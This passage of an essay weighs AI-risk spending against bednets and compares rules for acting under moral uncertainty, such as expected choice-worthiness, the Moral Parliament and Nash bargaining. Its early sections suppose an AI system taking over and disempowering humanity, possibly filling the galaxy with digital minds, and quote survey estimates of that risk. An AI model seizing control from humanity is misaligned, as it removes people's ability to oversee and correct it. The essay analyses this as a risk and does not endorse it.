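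Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single system able to manage the other risks. If that happened, getting AI right could be worth far more than his model implies. But a system with that much control could also make a bad outcome permanent.

### An AI takeover may not leave an empty future

An asteroid impact that kills everyone leaves no future lives to count, but an AI takeover could leave some. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a system pursuing almost any large goal would seek more resources and might settle other star systems to get them. It might also have use for a huge workforce, perhaps of AIs that matter morally.

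Newberry's unit counts every being that matters as much as a human. By that measure, an AI takeover followed by a galaxy full of digital persons might not lose any lives, and could add some. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this problem by stipulating that the catastrophe is at least as bad as extinction. Their calculation then uses the number of future lives as a proxy for the value humanity would lose, so it depends on a judgement about how good the AI's future would be.

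*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues, by contrast, that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people alive now but would not have the same moral weight as the loss of 10^23 future lives. This follows if the AI systems would have lives as good as the human lives they prevent. If the AI systems' lives would be miserable, a takeover could be worse than extinction.

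Most views in between make little difference to the comparison with bednets. If you expect the AI's future to be half as good as humanity's, the loss is half as large, and $100 of AI spending saves the equivalent of 50 lives instead of 100 on the restricted estimate. To bring that figure down to 0.025, you would have to expect the AI's future to keep more than 99.97% of the value. But if you expect the AI's future to be better than humanity's, preventing the takeover makes the long-term future worse, and the loss is greater if the future is larger.

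Thorstad notes a related problem for anyone who values large populations. Digital minds programmed to expand may be much more likely than humans to fill the available space, so someone who mainly wants there to be many lives might put the safety of digital populations ahead of human safety. He leaves readers to decide what to make of this.

If futures full of people can still differ greatly in value, preventing catastrophe is not the only thing worth doing. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, on the grounds that many other ways of improving the long-term future have comparable expected value.

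### The case for people alive today

The 0.1% in the AI calculation now looks very cautious. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, collect several higher estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe before 2070 at more than 10%.

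Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. Replacing Ord's 50% with this 80% would raise the risk to 16%. This is a rough update because the survey's definition covers only non-physical work. The 20% is also still one person's judgement.

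If the risk is anywhere near these estimates, preventing it might be worthwhile for the people it would kill, however many others come later. With eight billion people alive and everything else as in the original calculation, the cost per present life saved is:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.3% | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
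| 5% | 4 million | $250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

So AI spending matches bednets at a risk of about 0.3%, even if future people count for nothing. These figures are generous, because some takeovers would leave people alive but powerless. Many people alive now will also die of other causes before the end of the century, so only the risk in the next few decades counts in full. This argument therefore depends more on when a catastrophe might happen than on how long humanity would otherwise last.

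The table also keeps the assumption that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that made AI safety and policy a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. At that rate, a billion dollars would have lasted more than 30 years. The more companies, governments and foundations already spend, the less risk the next billion is likely to remove.

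A government can justify spending on catastrophic risk even if the same money would do more good buying bednets. Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a government funds a safety measure if the people it protects would value the benefit at more than the cost. They combine Ord's 10% for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which gives about a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century. For an average American, this means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

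MacAskill makes a similar calculation in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). The United States values a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that kills every American should be worth over $1 trillion to the country. By the same reasoning, the 0.001 percentage point reduction in risk that he and Greaves think a billion dollars can buy would be worth over $10 billion.

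Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should use the cost-benefit argument instead of the longtermist one. Many voters don't accept that it would be an enormous moral loss if future generations never existed. The longtermist argument could also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley believe a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

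The size of the future still affects how much to do about catastrophic risk and which projects to fund. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. These refuges would do little for most people alive now. They think governments should fund such projects only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them.

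## How much say a high-stakes theory should have

Estimates that $100 of AI spending saves 100 lives, or a trillion, only matter if future lives count morally. Someone who gives that view a 10% chance of being right needs a rule for combining it with the views that make up the other 90%. Newberry and Ord compare the main rules using the example of choosing what to have for dinner.

### Kira's dinner

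Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral theories. Three are forms of utilitarianism, which permits only the option that produces the most welfare, but they differ on whose welfare counts. The fourth forbids eating pork.

| | Only humans count (40%) | Pigs count, clams don't (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
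|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Theory, you follow whichever theory you find most likely, so Kira orders the pork pie. But the result depends on how you divide up the theories. Suppose you are 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism, but you split the 90% equally between ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version gets 9%, so egoism becomes your favourite theory, and you may do something you are 90% sure is wrong.

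My Favourite Option is the rule that you should choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. For Kira this is the linguine, at 50%, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Splitting a theory into versions no longer matters, as long as they agree about what to do. But the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. Kira loses only a little pleasure by skipping the pie if only humans count, but if pigs and clams count too, ordering the wrong dish means that animals suffered and died for it.

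Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness (MEC) takes the stakes into account. You score each option by how strong the moral reasons for it are on each theory, weight the scores by your credences and pick the highest average. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example with numbers. An agent has one third of her credence in Kant's ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and could tell a lie to avoid some trivial awkwardness. Telling the truth scores 10 for Kant and 1 for the utilitarian, while lying scores −100 and 2:

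Truth: (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4

Lie: (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32

So she should tell the truth, even though she thinks it's more likely that she ought to lie. Kira's example has no scores, but Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably lead her to choose the lentil curry, the only dish that involves neither pork nor harm to animals.

MEC needs a common scale for all the theories, and philosophers have no agreed way of making one. For example, it is hard to say how many clams would have to suffer for that to be as bad as breaking an absolute ban on pork.

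Even with a common scale, MEC leads to fanaticism. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. You might think this theory almost certainly false, but under MEC it could still determine most of what you do.

AI spending raises the same problem, as an example that is not in their paper shows. Suppose every theory you find plausible agrees that $100 of bednets saves 0.025 lives and that this is worth doing. One theory also counts all future lives, and the others see no value in AI spending. On a shared scale, AI spending matches bednets when:

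credence × 100 lives = 0.025, or a credence of 1 in 4,000

credence × 10^12 lives = 0.025, or a credence of 1 in 40 trillion

On the smaller estimate, a donor who is 99.97% sure that AI spending is worthless should still give all the money to it. The size of the future matters more to this donor than to someone who is certain that future lives count, because every increase in the total lowers the credence needed to justify the spending. The certain person's choice stays the same once the total is well above 25 billion.

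### The Moral Parliament

Bostrom suggested an alternative in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Bostrom (2009) called it a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right, in a short blog post titled *Moral uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord's paper is the first formal account of it.

Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so Kira's four theories would have 40, 30, 10 and 20. Before voting, the delegates can negotiate by trading votes on one issue for votes on another, or by proposing new options. Each then casts one vote, believing that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never find out.

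The trick is meant to make large groups bargain. Under an ordinary majority vote, a group with 51% of the delegates would never need to offer the others anything. If its members believe that even ten opposing votes could decide the matter, they have a reason to look for an option those ten would also accept. Newberry and Ord still count the votes in the normal way at the end, because a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone rejects.

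They expect Kira's delegates to settle on lentil curry because nobody strongly objects to it. But the curry is the worst dish on the menu for the 40 delegates who count only human welfare, so they would rather keep what they think is a 40% chance of pork pie. It seems other delegates would have to offer them support on another decision in exchange.

Higher stakes affect what a theory's delegates bargain for, but not how many delegates it has. In the AI example, a 10% credence in the theory that counts all future lives gives it 10 delegates out of 100, whether $100 saves 100 lives or a trillion. A credence of 1 in 4,000 would give it one delegate in 4,000.

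Ten delegates could still secure some money for AI work by giving up their votes on everything else in return. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

The ten could also look for a project that helps people alive now. Suppose it does 95% as much for present people as bednets and 20% as much for future people as the best AI work. Without a deal, the delegates expect a 90% chance of bednets and a 10% chance of AI work, so all 100 should prefer this project. If there is no such project and no trade to make, bednets win by 90 votes to 10 and AI work gets nothing.

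### Compromises and extremes

Newberry and Ord also argue that MEC tends to favour extreme options over compromises. They use a diagram, but the point can also be shown with numbers. Suppose each of two theories gives its own favourite option 10 points and the other's favourite 0, and both give a compromise 6. Under MEC the compromise wins only if your credence in each theory is between 40% and 60%. If your credence in one theory is 70%, its favourite averages 7 and beats the compromise. A compromise worth 4.5 to both can never win, because one of the extremes always averages at least 5.

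The parliament does better with the compromise worth 6 points. With a 70–30 split and no deal, the larger group expects 7 points from a vote and the smaller group expects 3. If they agree to cast 70 votes for the compromise and 30 for the larger group's favourite, the larger group expects 7.2 points and the smaller group 4.2. Both gain, and the compromise gets the most votes.

With equal numbers of delegates, a vote without a deal is worth 5 points to each side, so delegates who go by expected value would turn down the compromise worth 4.5. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament could choose an option like this. With these numbers, the version they prefer could do so only if the delegates disliked risk.

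### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Newberry and Ord consider it a major theoretical defect that the parliament's choices can go round in a circle. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories that rank three options like this:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Theories 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins with two thirds of the vote. Theories 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But theories 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Someone who used the parliament for each choice separately could therefore swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, ending up where they started. My Favourite Option has the same defect.

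Making decisions separately can also lead to a result that is worse according to every theory. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to supporting homeless people. She splits her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one.

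| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she considers both decisions together, she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision it ranks as more important. If she takes the decisions one at a time, no such trade is possible, and on the bargaining model that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, she should flip a fair coin for each. That gives her a 1 in 4 chance of both killing someone and leaving extinction risk reduction unfunded. Both theories rate that outcome at −9, when she could have chosen one that both rate at 9.

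So it helps to bundle decisions together, and the safest bundle contains every choice you will ever make. Newberry and Ord admit that nobody could work out what a parliament would decide about so many choices. They suggest using common sense about when to convene one, for instance when the moral stakes are significant and the options are clear. This advice is practical, but it doesn't solve the theoretical problem.

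There is also no agreed voting rule to borrow for the Moral Parliament. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and theorems about voting show that every method has at least one serious flaw. Fully specifying the Moral Parliament might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

A result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggests that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose you can save 100 lives for certain. Cutting the chance of success by 1% and multiplying the number of lives by a thousand looks like an improvement. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. If each step is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, you must prefer the last gamble to the certain rescue. You can avoid this by denying that "better than" carries over, or by rejecting one of the steps. Rejecting a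 step, which Beckstead calls timidity, means that no increase in the number of lives, however large, makes up for the slightly lower chance at that step.

Beckstead's argument is about uncertainty over facts, but Newberry and Ord think something similar holds for uncertainty over moral theories. The parliament avoids fanaticism, but it makes cyclic choices. They suggest that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may also be worth exploring. If Beckstead is right, every rule that avoids fanaticism has another serious fault, so MEC's fanaticism is not enough to rule it out.

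### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the bargaining and drop the parliament. They use a formula that economists use to predict agreements, the Nash bargaining solution. For two theories, you choose the option with the highest value of:

(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2)

The gain is how much better the option is, on that theory, than what happens if negotiations fail. Because the formula multiplies the gains, the theories' values don't need a common scale. If you multiply one theory's values by a million, every option's result goes up by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, so a theory gets no extra influence just because all its numbers are huge.

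But it isn't clear what it means for negotiations between moral theories to fail, and the result can depend heavily on how failure is defined. If failure would be terrible on a theory with 99% credence and only slightly bad on a theory with 1%, the second has a strong bargaining position and the outcome may favor it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that their approach is more resistant to fanaticism than MEC, but not immune. They at first tentatively rated it below at least one version of MEC overall. In the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

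In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a default for when there is no deal. Each theory gets a share of your money equal to your credence in it, which its representative can spend or trade. By default, the donor with 10% credence in the theory that counts all future lives would give 10% of the money to AI work, whereas Newberry and Ord's final count could leave AI work with nothing.

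Trade can still improve on the default. In one example, a donor is torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. By default, half her money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives do better if they agree that she should give everything to a malaria charity.

They also answer Jenny's problem by treating everything a person can decide at one time as a single decision. Jenny can easily make both her choices together, so she should. This seems right for Jenny, but many of the trades that matter for AI risk would be between decisions made years apart, such as what to study now and where to give money later, and nobody can plan all of those at once.

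### A bet on the size of the universe

The writer Wei Dai raised a different worry about trading in 2014, asking whether the potential of our universe might be too small to care about. Delegates who count future lives care far more about what happens if the future is enormous than if it is only large. So before anyone knows which it is, they would promise the other delegates their votes in the smaller case in return for extra votes in the larger one.

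Suppose they make such a bet about whether humanity can settle space, and it turns out we can't. The future still holds perhaps 10^14 lives, and $100 of AI spending might still save 100 of them. But the delegates who care about those lives have traded their votes away, so the parliament ignores the lives. Both sides had good reason to make the bet, but it seems strange to stop counting 10^14 lives because there might have been more.

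In richard_ngo's (2019) thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called this a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it. One possible reply is to enforce only the deals that delegates would have made if they had known then what you know now. That would cancel the bet about space, but it would also rule out trades under uncertainty that every delegate welcomed at the time. Finding such trades is much of the point of having a parliament.

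### Attempts to rescue MEC

Ord also co-wrote the main defence of MEC, *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). According to Baker, they reply to the charge of fanaticism that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral theories too.

Baker doubts this. One popular solution for ordinary decisions is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be for you. But total utilitarianism has no such limit, since each extra happy life makes the world better by the same amount. Even if you think that theory is wrong, its enormous values go into the average as long as you give it some credence.

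Another repair is to rescale the theories so that the spread between good and bad options is the same on each. Baker argues that this avoids fanaticism only by making MEC insensitive to stakes, which was its main advantage over My Favourite Option. Rescaling can also produce odd results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count as well as humans and has these proposals to choose from:

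| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

If the theories get equal credence and each is rescaled so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, disease eradication beats cash by 1.4 to 1 without the rat experiments on the list. Adding them stretches the scale of the theory on which all animals count, and cash then wins by about 1.86 to 1.83. So a proposal that nobody would fund changes which of the others gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that you can avoid this by ignoring any option if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. That fixes the rat example but does not address Baker's complaint about stakes.

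### Parliaments in use

Some donors already divide their money between worldviews, or sets of moral and factual assumptions. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy as an example. Rethink Priorities' online Moral Parliament Tool lets users assign delegates to worldviews and compare the funding that results from different rules, including My Favourite Theory, MEC and Nash bargaining. Some of the rules favour work on global catastrophic risks, and others spread the money more widely. Members of the Rethink Priorities team said they were struck by how much difference the choice of rule makes.

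In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The fund gives each worldview a weight based on credence. *Cross cause fund our first distribution round* explains that the fund uses several methods to combine the worldviews because there is no agreed one. This protects donors from relying on a single flawed method, but somebody still has to decide which methods to include. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* warns that the philosophical evidence is too weak to justify confidence that preventing global catastrophes is the best use of money.

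In the fund's model, funds that don't work on AI risk also have less value under worldviews with a meaningful chance of an AI catastrophe soon, because the catastrophe could wipe out some of the good those funds do. A donor who cares only about people alive today could value bednets a little less for the same reason.
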